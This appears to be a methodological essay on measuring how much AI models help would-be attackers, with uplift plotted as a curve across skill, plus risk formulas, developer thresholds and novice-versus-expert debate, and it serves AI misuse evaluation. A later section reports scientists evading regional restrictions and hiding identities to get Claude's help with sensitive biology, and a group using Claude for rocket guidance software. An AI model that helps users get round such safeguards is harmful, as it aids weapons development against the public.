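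Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should plan for combined analysis from the start by reporting key moderators and group sizes and putting anonymised participant data in a public repository. Sharing data is harder in misuse research because chat transcripts and notebooks may contain dangerous details, but a comparison by skill doesn't need them. For a yes-or-no outcome and two skill groups, it is enough to report the number of successes and the total number of people in each of the four combinations of skill and access. Teams that can't release individual records could publish those counts for several bands of pre-test scores, or run the same analysis code on their own data and share only the coefficients and standard errors.

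## Reporting uplift as a curve across skill

Success counts for several bands of pre-test scores already form a rough uplift curve. With narrower bands and more people in each, they would approach

τ(s) = μ₁(s) − μ₀(s)

where s is a person's skill before the trial, μ₁(s) is the success rate with access among people of that skill, and μ₀(s) is their success rate without it. This is the CATE with skill as the only characteristic. Plotting it as a curve can show where uplift peaks and where it falls to almost nothing.

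Researchers should plot μ₁ and μ₀ beside τ, because the same uplift can mean very different things.

| | Without access | With access | Uplift | Odds multiplied by | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1% | 11% | 10 points | 12.2 | 10% |
| Group B | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 2.25 | 50% |

A graph of τ alone would show both groups at 10 points. But hardly anyone in group A could do the task without the model, and one in nine can with it, while most of group B could already do it unaided. The summary of the RAND cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues gives the novices' gain of 18 points without the two success rates, so readers can't tell whether success rose from 2% to 20% or from 70% to 88%.

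According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, the CONSORT guidelines for reporting medical trials similarly recommend giving both relative and absolute effects. A 20% relative cut in risk could be a fall from 80% to 64%, or from 5% to 4%.

### Building a curve from trial data

Suppose 150 people take a pre-test scored from 0 to 100. Researchers sort them into five bands and randomise AI access within each band, with 15 people per arm. Assume that a person's unaided log-odds of success are score/20 − 3.5, and that access adds 1 to everyone's log-odds (the constant-shift model). The counts below are the model's predictions rounded to whole numbers, so they leave out chance variation.

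| Score | True uplift | Successes without access | Successes with access | Measured uplift | Pointwise 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 7 | −15 to +28 | −21 to +35 |
| 30 | 15 | 2 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 13 | −15 to +42 | −24 to +50 |
| 50 | 23 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 27 | −7 to +60 | −18 to +71 |
| 70 | 23 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 27 | −7 to +60 | −18 to +71 |
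| 90 | 15 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 13 | −15 to +42 | −24 to +50 |

The horizontal axis should be a score that means the same thing in every trial. Percentiles vary in meaning because the median undergraduate and the median security professional have very different skills. Researchers can instead plot raw scores from the same pre-test. To show what those scores mean, they can give the test to a few reference groups, such as first-year students and working professionals, and mark each group's median on the axis. Stretching part of the axis changes how steep the curve looks there, but it can't turn a rising curve into a falling one. Ballarini, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *A critical review of graphics for subgroup analyses in clinical trials*, prefer a true scale to equally spaced points because it shows whether the estimates cover a wide or a narrow range.

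A histogram for each arm should appear below the curve to show where participants' scores lie. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, give an example of what can go wrong without one. It comes from an earlier study of whether authorisation by the UN Security Council raises a US president's approval ratings during military disputes. The study's graph showed a larger effect when American and Council preferences were further apart, but six cases with authorisation produced almost all of the slope. There were hardly any cases, with or without authorisation, at the end of the graph where the effect looked largest.

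A regression will give an estimate for any score, including scores that no participant had, so researchers have to decide where to end the curve. In one type of plot, Ballarini and colleagues leave an area blank if fewer than 20 patients are close to it. In the Active Site laboratory trial, 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of experience, so a curve from that trial would have to end not far above 10.

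The line should start from a simple formula. A logistic regression with one term for skill and one for access, fitted to the simulated counts, estimates a shift of about 1.0 in log-odds, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.8. At a score of 50, this puts uplift between about 4 and 42 points, whereas an estimate from only the 30 people in that band ranges from −7 to +60. The formula is more precise because it assumes the curve's shape. Any constant shift in log-odds produces a peak in percentage points, so the peak in the fitted curve comes from that assumption and not from the data. A skill × access term would let the shift vary with skill, but with 150 people the estimated difference in shift between scores of 10 and 90 would be uncertain by about 2.7 in either direction, compared with a shift of only about 1.

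Liu and colleagues recommend checking a fitted line against separate estimates for a few bins, as in the table. They applied this check to a study of how presidential elections affect the number of parties in legislative elections. The straight line implied that the effect rose steadily with the number of presidential candidates, but the binned estimates were slightly negative, then clearly negative, then close to zero. More flexible methods, which estimate the shape of the curve from the data, generally need larger samples.

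### Two kinds of uncertainty band

A pointwise 95% interval has a 95% chance of covering the true uplift at one score. With five separate groups of people, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. For this, each interval in the simulated trial has to extend 2.57 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

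Neighbouring points on a smooth curve depend on many of the same people, so their errors are related and this simple calculation no longer works. Liu and colleagues use a bootstrap instead:

1. Draw a new sample from the trial's own participants, allowing repeats, and refit the curve. Do this many times.
2. At each score, find the range that contains the middle 95% of the refitted curves.
3. Widen all these ranges together until 95% of the refitted curves stay inside them at every score.

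The pointwise interval suits a question about a single group that researchers named in advance, such as novices with a score of 10, but claims about the curve's shape need the simultaneous band. *A Uniform Confidence Band for the Marginal Treatment Effect Function* (2025) notes that many economics papers plot pointwise bands even though their main interest is the curve's shape. Researchers who choose the highest point after seeing the curve and quote its pointwise interval make the same mistake as those who test many subgroups and report the largest difference.

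### What 150 participants leave open

In the simulated trial, access raises the success rate from 25 of 75 to 38 of 75, an average gain of 17 percentage points with a 95% interval of about +2 to +33. The shape of the uplift curve across skill is less clear. The table compares the measured uplifts with four possible curves. A curve's misfit is the sum, over the five skill bands, of the squared distance between the measured uplift and the curve, with distance measured in standard errors. A curve is incompatible with the data at the 5% level if its misfit is above 11.1.

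| Possible curve | Uplift at scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked (the truth) | 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 | 0.1 |
| Rising | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 1.3 |
| Flat | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 1.5 |
| Falling | 25, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 4.8 |

None of the four comes close to rejection. Developers who believe AI mainly helps novices could cite this trial, and so could those who believe it mainly helps experts. With the same five bands, researchers would need about 1,700 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a flat curve. A larger or more sharply peaked effect would be easier to detect, but most uplift trials have fewer than 150 participants.

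### Reading the curves horizontally

The vertical distance between the two outcome curves is the uplift. The horizontal distance measures how much more skilled a person would have to be to do equally well without the model. If μ₀(s′) = μ₁(s), an unaided person of skill s′ succeeds as often as an assisted person of skill s, and the skill-equivalent gain is s′ − s.

In the simulation, people who score 30 on the pre-test succeed 27% of the time with access. Unaided people need a score of 50 to do as well, so access has the same effect as 20 more points. This is also true for people who score 10, 50 and 70, although their uplifts range from 7 to 23 percentage points. The effect in points is constant because access adds a fixed amount to log-odds, and so does each extra point on the pre-test. If scores are anchored to familiar levels of training, the result is easy to understand. For example,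 access might be equivalent to the gap between a first-year student and a graduate.

The calculation has a single answer only if μ₀ rises with skill throughout and reaches the level of μ₁(s) somewhere in the trial. Simulated participants who score 90 succeed 88% of the time with access. Matching that without access would take a score of 110, but the test's maximum is 100, so researchers can report only that the gain is more than 10 points. If μ₀ is flat, as on RAND's harder attack chains, where almost nobody succeeded, participants at no skill level in the trial match an agent that solves them. If μ₀ rises, dips and rises again, several skill levels may match.

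Small estimation errors can also cause large errors in the skill-equivalent gain where μ₀ is nearly flat. In the simulation, if the estimate of μ₁ is 5 percentage points too high, the gain will be about 4 points too high where μ₀ is steepest and about 8 points too high for people with a score of 10.

Zhang and colleagues made a horizontal comparison when they set novices with LLMs against experts without them. The assisted novices outscored the experts on the virology test but scored below them on the molecular biology test. An assisted novice who matches an unaided expert on one test may be far behind on another task, or on the same task if the model gives a wrong answer. The comparison is also between different people, so it doesn't show that training a novice up to a score of s′ would have the same effect as giving them the model.

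### Precedents in medicine and marketing

The subpopulation treatment effect pattern plot (STEPP) shows how a drug's effect varies with a continuous measurement such as age. It estimates the effect in overlapping groups of patients and plots the results in order of that measurement. Ballarini and colleagues apply it to 475 men in a prostate cancer trial, with about 40 patients in each group and about 30 shared between neighbouring groups. They plot pointwise and simultaneous confidence bands and a line for the overall effect. The estimates stay near that line except at the youngest and oldest ages, where the intervals still include it.

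STEPP suits uplift research in one respect, because it needs no formula for the curve's shape. *Identifying Subpopulations with Distinct Response to Treatment Using Plasma Biomarkers*, an analysis of a heart failure trial, describes three STEPP plots, showing the outcomes under each treatment, their difference and their ratio. But the groups in that analysis had up to 150 to 300 patients each, and a typical uplift trial would not fill one of them. If a 150-person trial used groups of 40, each starting 10 people further up the skill ranking than the last, it would give 12 estimates, each with a standard error of about 16 percentage points at a 50% success rate. Neighbouring estimates would share three-quarters of their participants, so random errors would look like smooth waves in the curve. *Investigating treatment-effect modification by a continuous covariate in IPD meta-analysis* notes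 that the results depend heavily on group size.

*A Novel Approach to Assess the Predictiveness of a Continuous Biomarker* describes a test that guards against chance findings when outcomes are yes-or-no. The analyst finds the group whose effect differs most from the overall effect, relative to its standard error, then reshuffles the data to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Uplift researchers could run this test before describing any bump in a curve.

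A second medical approach combines many measurements into one. Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*, propose sorting patients by their predicted risk of a bad outcome without treatment, and then reporting event rates in both arms for each level of risk. This is based on their sample table:

| Predicted risk | Events in control arm | Events in treated arm | Events prevented per 100 patients |
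|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 3.5% | 3.9% | −0.4 |
| 5% to 15% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 3.1 |
| Over 15% | 21.3% | 12.4% | 8.9 |
| Everyone | 11.1% | 7.8% | 3.3 |

The average of 3.3 describes the middle group fairly well and the other two badly. Such differences should be common, since Kent and colleagues report that the highest-risk quarter of patients often has 5 to 20 times as many events as the lowest-risk quarter. They also want trial reports to show the distribution of predicted risk in each arm, the equivalent of a histogram under an uplift curve.

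For uplift, predicted success without AI takes the place of predicted risk, and it is based on a pre-test, training and past experience together. Kent and colleagues prefer a prediction formula from outside the trial, but researchers who have to build their own should fit it to both arms. A formula fitted only to the control arm will partly reflect chance results in that arm, so control participants with high predictions will tend to have done better than their skill would suggest. Uplift will then look too small among skilled people and too large among unskilled ones, which is the pattern many people already expect. These methods are not yet routine even in medicine. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a scoping review, finds that most trial reports still compare subgroups one characteristic at a time.

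Marketing analysts already use "uplift curve" for a different graph. They rank customers by predicted effect, largest first, and plot the total gain from treating the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. In the simulated trial, a perfect ranking would start with the people who scored 50 and 70. Giving access to those people, who make up 40% of the group, would produce 9.2 extra successes per 100 people in the whole group, compared with 6.7 for a random 40%. The graph is a good test of whether a prediction method has found real differences, if the analyst draws it with people whose data were not used to make the ranking. But it can't show whether those who gain most are novices or experts, because it orders people by predicted effect, not skill.

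### Objections to curves

A person who knows a lot of biology can still be clumsy at the bench or bad at using chatbots. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that several practitioners saw participants with access use the models less than expected, while others saw participants rely on them so much that they forgot they could still search the internet. A curve over domain skill averages across these differences, as any conditional average treatment effect (CATE) does.

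This limits what a curve can show, but a single average hides the same differences and more. With enough participants, researchers can draw separate curves for people with high and low AI literacy. Otherwise they can train everyone to use the tools first, in which case the caption should state that the curve describes trained users. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM* thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum danger should have this training or already know the tools. Predicted unaided success captures several dimensions of domain skill at once, but it can miss AI literacy, which may help people little until they have access to the model.

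A smooth line can also suggest precision that the data lack. In the simulated trial, the fitted line has a neat peak, but the data are also consistent with a flat line. Dividing people into novices and experts doesn't avoid this problem, because it replaces the line with a step, as if uplift were constant within each group and jumped at the cut-off. It's better to make the uncertainty as prominent as the line by plotting the binned estimates, the simultaneous band, and two or three other curves that fit about equally well. If a horizontal line fits inside the band, the caption should state that uplift may not vary with skill at all.

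Some people worry that detailed curves could help attackers. A curve contains no instructions, but a would-be attacker could learn from it that people with similar training succeed with a particular model, or which stage of a project a model makes easy. Separate curves for each step of a task are riskier than one curve for the whole task. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended advisory boards with security experts to judge such risks. The interviewees thought about disclosure in terms of how much detail each audience should get. For example, a government body could see the curves for each step, while the public saw a few broad bands and a general description of the task.

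Readers also can't interpret a curve if developers keep the details of the test secret. Another interviewee complained that developers' reports on their models often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice test or carried out a long planning exercise. Most such details are harmless to publish.

The most serious objection is that a curve goes out of date as fast as the model it was measured on. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a February 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber task leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here means how long the task takes human experts. Aguirre and colleagues started their trial in September 2025 and published it at the end of May 2026. At that rate, the length would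 have more than tripled between those dates.

But only one of the two outcome curves depends on the new model. The pre-test, the anchors and the unaided curve μ₀ stay usable for longer, and researchers can combine them with later measurements of what a model does alone. For example, if a new agent completes the simulated task 90% of the time, whoever starts it, subtracting the old unaided success rates from 90% gives a new uplift curve without a new trial.

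| Score | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift from the chatbot | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 |
| Predicted uplift from the agent | 85 | 78 | 63 | 40 | 17 |

The uplift curve no longer has a peak, and the least skilled users now gain the most. Updating an older curve requires results like those of Sperisen and colleagues, who reran RAND's challenges with agents. Such an update still assumes that novices can run the agent, and the old control arm becomes less relevant as AI spreads into search engines and other everyday tools. Each curve should therefore carry the date and version of the model, and any update should be labelled as a prediction.

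A date also helps to separate how well people can use a model now from how well they will use it after a few years of practice. One of Paskov's interviewees thought people often confuse the two. A trial curve measures the first, but the second usually matters more for a decision to release the model.

### When a trial is too small for a curve

Most uplift trials are too small to reveal a curve's shape, and their authors shouldn't draw one. They can still publish enough for others to use:

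- the number of participants and successes in each arm, for two or three skill bands chosen in advance
- the uplift in each band as a difference and as a ratio, and the gap between the bands' uplifts, all with 95% intervals
- the pre-test, the cut-offs between bands, and the lowest, median and highest scores in each arm
- participants' AI literacy and any training they received
- the model's version and safeguards, the dates, the time allowed, and what the control arm could use
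- the patterns across skill that the data can't exclude

Raw counts matter most where success is rare. If none of 15 novices succeeds, a table of percentages will show 0%, but the true success rate could be as high as 18%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests at least 100 people with access as a reasonable starting point for detecting success that occurs about 1% of the time. Even then, there is a 37% chance that nobody succeeds. The paper also says that a truly representative sample is probably impossible, so it recommends that researchers record as much about each participant as ethics rules allow.

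*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a one-sentence template for reporting results, which includes the population, the task, the type of access, the effect with its interval, the alternative and the period. For the simulated trial, with an invented time limit of eight hours, the sentence might read: "Among 150 people with pre-test scores from 10 to 90, eight hours of access to the model raised completion of the task by 17 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 33) compared with internet search." A second sentence should cover skill: "The trial was too small to show whether uplift rises, falls or peaks as skill increases, and it included nobody with a pre-test score above 90."

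## From uplift curves to judgements of risk

To turn an uplift curve into an estimate of how much harm a model adds, officials also need to know how many people at each level of skill will attempt an attack, and how much damage a success would do:

added harm = Σ n(x) × τ(x) × h(x)

Here n(x) is the number of attempts by people of type x, h(x) is the average harm from a successful attempt by someone of that type, and Σ means the sum over all types. In the running example, access raises the success rate of low-skilled users by 4 percentage points and that of skilled users by 20. Suppose low-skilled people make 1,000 attempts and skilled people make 10.

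| | Attempts | Uplift | Extra successes | Added harm if every success does 1 unit | Added harm if a skilled success does 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | 1,000 | 4 points | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Skilled | 10 | 20 points | 2 | 2 | 100 |

If every success does the same damage, low-skilled attackers account for 95% of the added harm, because they make 100 times as many attempts as skilled attackers, though access raises their chance of success on each attempt by only a fifth as much. Skilled attackers account for most of the added harm if each of their successes does more than 20 times as much damage as a low-skilled one. At 50 times, they account for 71%.

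A trial can estimate only the uplift, and the number of attempts and the harm per success are usually much less certain. Suppose officials think that skilled people will make between 1 and 100 attempts, and that each success would do between 5 and 500 units of harm. With an uplift of 20 points, the added harm from skilled attackers could be anywhere from 1 unit to 10,000. A larger trial would hardly narrow that range. It is often more useful to work out what officials would have to believe to change their decision. In this example, if less skilled people make N times as many attempts as skilled people, skilled attackers matter more when each of their successes does more than N/5 times as much harm.

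The same calculation applies to a whole curve. In this table, the chatbot's uplift figures come from the simulated trial of 150 people, and the figures for attempts and harm are invented.

| Pre-test score | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Uplift (points) | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 |
| Extra successes | 70 | 45 | 23 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Harm per success | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
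| Added harm | 70 | 135 | 230 | 207 | 150 |

The lowest scorers have the most extra successes, but people who score 50 add the most harm. A comparison of only novices and experts would leave out this middle group.

### What the formula holds fixed

The formula assumes that a model changes attackers' chances of success but not the number of attempts. A trial can't test this, because the researchers give everybody the task. Suppose people would make n₀ attempts without the model and n₁ with it, and succeed at rates p₀ and p₁. Then

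change in successes = n₁p₁ − n₀p₀ = n₀(p₁ − p₀) + (n₁ − n₀)p₁

The term n₀(p₁ − p₀) is the uplift calculation. The other term covers attempts that happen only because the model exists, and it multiplies them by the full success rate, p₁. Suppose the model makes a project look feasible and low-skilled attempts double to 2,000. The 1,000 new attempts succeed 6% of the time, which adds 60 successes to the 40 from uplift, for 100 extra in total. Some of the newcomers might otherwise have attacked in another way, so part of this harm would replace other harm. The number of attempts could also fall if people fear that an AI company will notice them and tell the police.

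In cyberattacks, agents can let one person make many more attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, agents did nearly all the work in an operation that collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Case studies like these have no control arm, so they can't provide a value for τ. But they suggest that some of the added harm comes from more attempts, which a trial with one attempt per participant would miss.

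Repeated attempts can also change who gains most. Suppose an attacker can try ten times and needs only one success, and each attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others. Access would raise a low-skilled attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 18% to 46%, a gain of 28 points. A skilled attacker would gain less than 1 point, because they would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts without access. But people who lack an essential skill may fail every time for the same reason, so the low-skilled attacker's gain is probably between 4 points, the gain from a single attempt, and 28.

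Safeguards also affect the calculation. If they prevent 90% of low-skilled attackers and 30% of skilled ones from getting useful help, the added harm in the 50-unit case falls from 40 to 4 units from low-skilled attackers and from 100 to 70 from skilled ones. Skilled attackers then account for 95% of the remaining added harm. If a company protects its model well against novices, most of the remaining risk may therefore come from experts.

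### Thresholds that name particular users

Developers' safety policies already distinguish between types of user. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons. The company calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its model reports, and recently changed the wording of CB-2.

| Threshold | User | Help that would cross it |
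|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help with a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| CB-2, April 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help with a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| CB-2, July 2026 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Replacing one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in work on a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 |

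The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly distinguishes between helping novices create known threats and helping experts develop new ones.

The earlier wording of CB-2 was hard to apply, because nearly any useful tool helps a team of experts. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that under a "very literal reading" this model and many others already gave such teams "significant help" by making them more productive in general. Anthropic argued that it had instead meant a major change in what a team could do, of the kind that continuous access to a world-leading expert would bring. It revised the wording in May, and according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the new threshold should "better track the threat model of concern".

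The old wording concerned the vertical distance between the two outcome curves, which is how much a model improves a team's chances. The new wording is closer to the horizontal distance, because its test is whether a team with the model can do what would otherwise require a rare specialist. This excludes ordinary productivity gains, but it can also exclude large gains in the chance of success. Suppose a team would succeed 5% of the time alone, 25% with the model and 40% with the specialist. The model makes success five times as likely, but it doesn't replace the specialist.

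Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 didn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September 2026, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. To know how much a model below CB-2 adds to the risk from skilled teams, readers need an estimate of uplift as well as the threshold judgement.

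CB-1 still depends on the word "significantly", which the policy doesn't quantify. Under the risk formula, a numerical threshold would have to account for the number of attempts at each skill level and the harm per success. If there were 1,000 low-skilled attempts and 10 skilled ones, and a skilled success did 50 times as much harm, an uplift of 1 percentage point for low-skilled attackers would add as much expected harm as an uplift of 2 points for skilled attackers. A company willing to tolerate equal added harm from each group would therefore set the skilled threshold twice as high as the low-skilled one. Different guesses about attempts and harm would change that ratio.

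The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Anthropic measures chemical and biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, and the current CB-2 threshold uses the best AI models of that year. A fixed date avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases add up unnoticed, but it doesn't show how much one release adds when attackers can already use something nearly as good. The model in the earlier example added 4 percentage points over internet search but 1 point over an older model, so 1,000 attempts would give 40 extra successes compared with search and 10 compared with the older model. A trial also can't easily reproduce the conditions of 2023, since participants in the control arm search today's internet.

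Trial participants may also differ from the users a threshold describes. Someone with a biology degree and a year of laboratory work could fit CB-1, but the Active Site trial excluded such people, so it provides little evidence about that part of the CB-1 group.

### Whether to measure novices or experts

Biosecurity researchers and commentators disagree about which users to study first. The case for novices has four premises:

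1. Many more people lack biological training than have it.
2. People with and without training are about equally likely to attempt an attack.
3. Access to a model meaningfully raises an untrained person's chance of success.
4. A success by an untrained person would do about as much harm as one by an expert.

If all four are true, most of the added harm comes from novices. The first is clearly true, and the difference in numbers can be large. If a country had 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack, there would be about 100 untrained attackers and, on average, 0.1 trained ones. Access would have to add 1,000 times as much harm per trained attacker as per untrained attacker for the two groups to add equal harm.

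Critics of the second premise point to past attackers. Members with graduate training in science worked on weapons for Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. These cases show that some experts do attack, but they are poor evidence about how many novices would try. Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, while experts make 10 attempts, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The expected number of successes is 0.01 for novices and 1 for experts, so experts would carry out almost all successful attacks even though novices made 99% of the attempts. If a model raised the novices' chance of success to 1% per attempt, it would add about 10 expected successes.

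Uplift trials can test only the third premise. The fourth is the most doubtful, because a strong team might create something new while a novice copies a known weapon. Anthropic's two thresholds reflect this difference between new and known weapons, although CB-1 also concerns catastrophic damage.

The case for experts is mainly about timing:

1. Experts know what to ask a model and are better at recognising wrong answers.
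2. They therefore benefit from a given level of AI capability before novices do.
3. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, experts have already been gaining for a while.
4. A company that waits for evidence of novice uplift will therefore act too late.

The second premise doesn't always follow from the first. Under substitution, novices benefit first, and RAND's tests of agents on its cyber challenges suggest this can happen in practice. In long laboratory projects, where a user must combine advice with judgement and manual work, experts may well benefit first. However, no trial with current models has compared the two groups in the laboratory.

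Even if experts benefit first, and their uplift provides the earliest warning, novices could later add more harm because there are so many of them. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because one is mostly asking who will add the most harm and the other is asking whose gains will appear first. A developer needs an estimate for novices to decide how strictly to filter a public chatbot, but has more reason to study experts when judging whether next year's models will need stronger protection.

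Experts, however, are harder to study because they start from very different levels. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with 20 years of virology may both count as experts. Random assignment still makes the estimated average effect unbiased, but the estimate is less precise. If the standard deviation of experts' scores is three times that of novices' scores, a trial needs nine times as many experts for the same standard error. A crossover trial would remove much of this variation, but only for tasks where carry-over is unlikely.

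CB-2 raises a further difficulty because it concerns teams. If researchers recruited 150 experts in teams of ten, they would have 15 teams to randomise, with seven or eight per arm. Those teams would also need money and months of work to resemble the ones in the policy, whereas the biologists in Anthropic's protocol trial had 16 hours.

### How much protection inexperience gives

Part of the dispute about novices is whether their lack of tacit knowledge will keep their uplift near zero, however good a model's advice becomes. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026 by SecureBio, object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long people take to acquire them:

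| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they claim the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, so inexperience would delay an attacker rather than stop them. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

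Those figures show that basic laboratory skills are common. But most of these students had teachers, equipment and colleagues, so the figures are weaker evidence about someone working alone. In the Active Site task that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed, manual inexperience was a serious but surmountable obstacle, since 41% of the LLM users who chose correctly then completed the work by hand. It is still disputed whether a dangerous project would also require judgement that takes years to acquire, and the public trials don't resolve this.

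Attackers can move along the uplift curve by training. In the simulated trial, a person who scores 10 has a 5% chance of success without the model. Access alone raises this to 12%, as does enough training to reach a score of 30. Both together raise it to 27%, a gain of 22 percentage points, compared with about 7 from either alone. The figures for training assume that a newly trained person would do as well as people who already score 30, which a trial that randomises only access can't establish. Still, an official who considers only attackers' present skill could underestimate what a novice might do after training.

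### Scientists who used Claude for sensitive research

The biology section of Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report is unusual because it is about trained users. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have both beneficial and harmful uses. The company stresses that it isn't claiming that any of them intended harm. It acted partly because users had evaded its regional restrictions and, in several cases, had hidden who they were or what they were doing.

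The amount of help varied. One researcher planned and analysed work on avian influenza over several weeks and thousands of messages. Anthropic's filters kept this person on its weakest models, and the company estimates that the uplift was limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, the more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. Two projects on venoms and toxins went largely unhindered. Anthropic says this was by design, because the filter was meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons.

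These cases support one part of the argument for studying experts, which is that skilled people want this help and will go to some trouble to get it, and that safeguards designed around novices may not cover their work. The cases don't show how much more the scientists achieved than they would have without Claude. Anthropic's investigators estimated uplift by reading the exchanges, with no comparison group, and a scientist who can write a grant application unaided may only have saved time.

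The cases also do not provide a value for n(x), the number of attempts. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Counting all 35 as attempted attacks would greatly overstate the number of attempts, but counting only users who state a harmful aim would miss careful attackers. Anthropic observes that open malice often indicates a lack of sophistication. Suppose that a company detects 50% of novice attackers and 5% of expert ones. If it finds 50 novices and 1 expert, the true numbers are about 100 and 20, so the ratio of novices to experts in its records is ten times too high.

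The company's report also includes attackers who don't fit on a single scale of skill. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers. The group already had access to weapons hardware and expertise with it, but needed help with guidance software. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. A pre-test in one field would give a misleading picture of such a group's abilities, because the model is valuable to them for filling a particular gap.

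### From trial participants to attackers

Paskov and colleagues warn that the students and professionals who stand in for attackers in trials also face different incentives and constraints. An attacker may work harder than a paid volunteer, for much longer and with more money, but must keep the project secret and obtain equipment that a trial would supply. A trial could therefore overestimate or underestimate uplift among attackers even if its participants had the same skills as attackers.

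Researchers can study some of these differences directly, for example by randomly offering some participants a large bonus for finishing and testing whether uplift is greater among them. But Paskov and colleagues point out that incentives may also encourage the control group to cheat by using AI. Without such an experiment, officials can at least work out how much attackers would need to differ from participants to change a decision. If a trial finds a gain of 4 points and officials would act on a gain of 10, attackers would have to benefit 2.5 times as much as participants.

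Attackers can also choose their own method, whereas a trial usually tests one. Suppose low-skilled people succeed 2% of the time by method A, with or without the model, and the model raises their success rate by method B from 1% to 9%. A trial of method A would find no uplift. An attacker who always picked the better method would go from 2% to 9%, a gain of 7 percentage points. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said more generally that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule it out on others.

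Reweighting can correct for one kind of mismatch, a difference in the mix of people. If q(x) is the share of attackers who are of type x, their average uplift is

Σ q(x) × τ(x)

so researchers can take each group's effect from the trial and average the effects using attackers' shares instead of participants'. This works only if three conditions hold. Somebody has to know the attackers' shares, at least roughly. Within each type, access must help attackers as much as it helps participants. And the trial must include people of every type.

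Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise when the trial includes few people of a type common among attackers. Suppose 135 of a trial's 150 participants are undergraduates and 15 are laboratory technicians, but officials think that attackers are evenly divided between the two. At a 50% success rate, the average uplift in the trial has a standard error of 8.2 points. Reweighting raises the standard error to 13.6 points, because the 15 technicians now count for half of the estimate. This is only as precise as a trial of 54 people split evenly between the two groups.

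If a trial includes no attackers of a given type, it provides no estimate of their uplift to reweight. Suppose 70% of attackers are low-skilled, with an uplift of 4 points, and 30% are experienced biologists, whom the trial didn't recruit. If the biologists would succeed 40% of the time unaided, their uplift could be anywhere from −40 to +60 points, so the average for all attackers could be anywhere from about −9 to +21. An analyst who left the biologists out would report 4 points without reporting this range.

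Other evidence can narrow this range. If the model alone completes the task 50% of the time, and biologists would let it do the task whenever that improved their chances, they should gain at least 10 points. The average for all attackers would then be between about 6 and 21 points. The lower limit depends on an assumption about how biologists would use the model, so officials should report it separately from what the trial measured. A small trial with experienced biologists would test that assumption.
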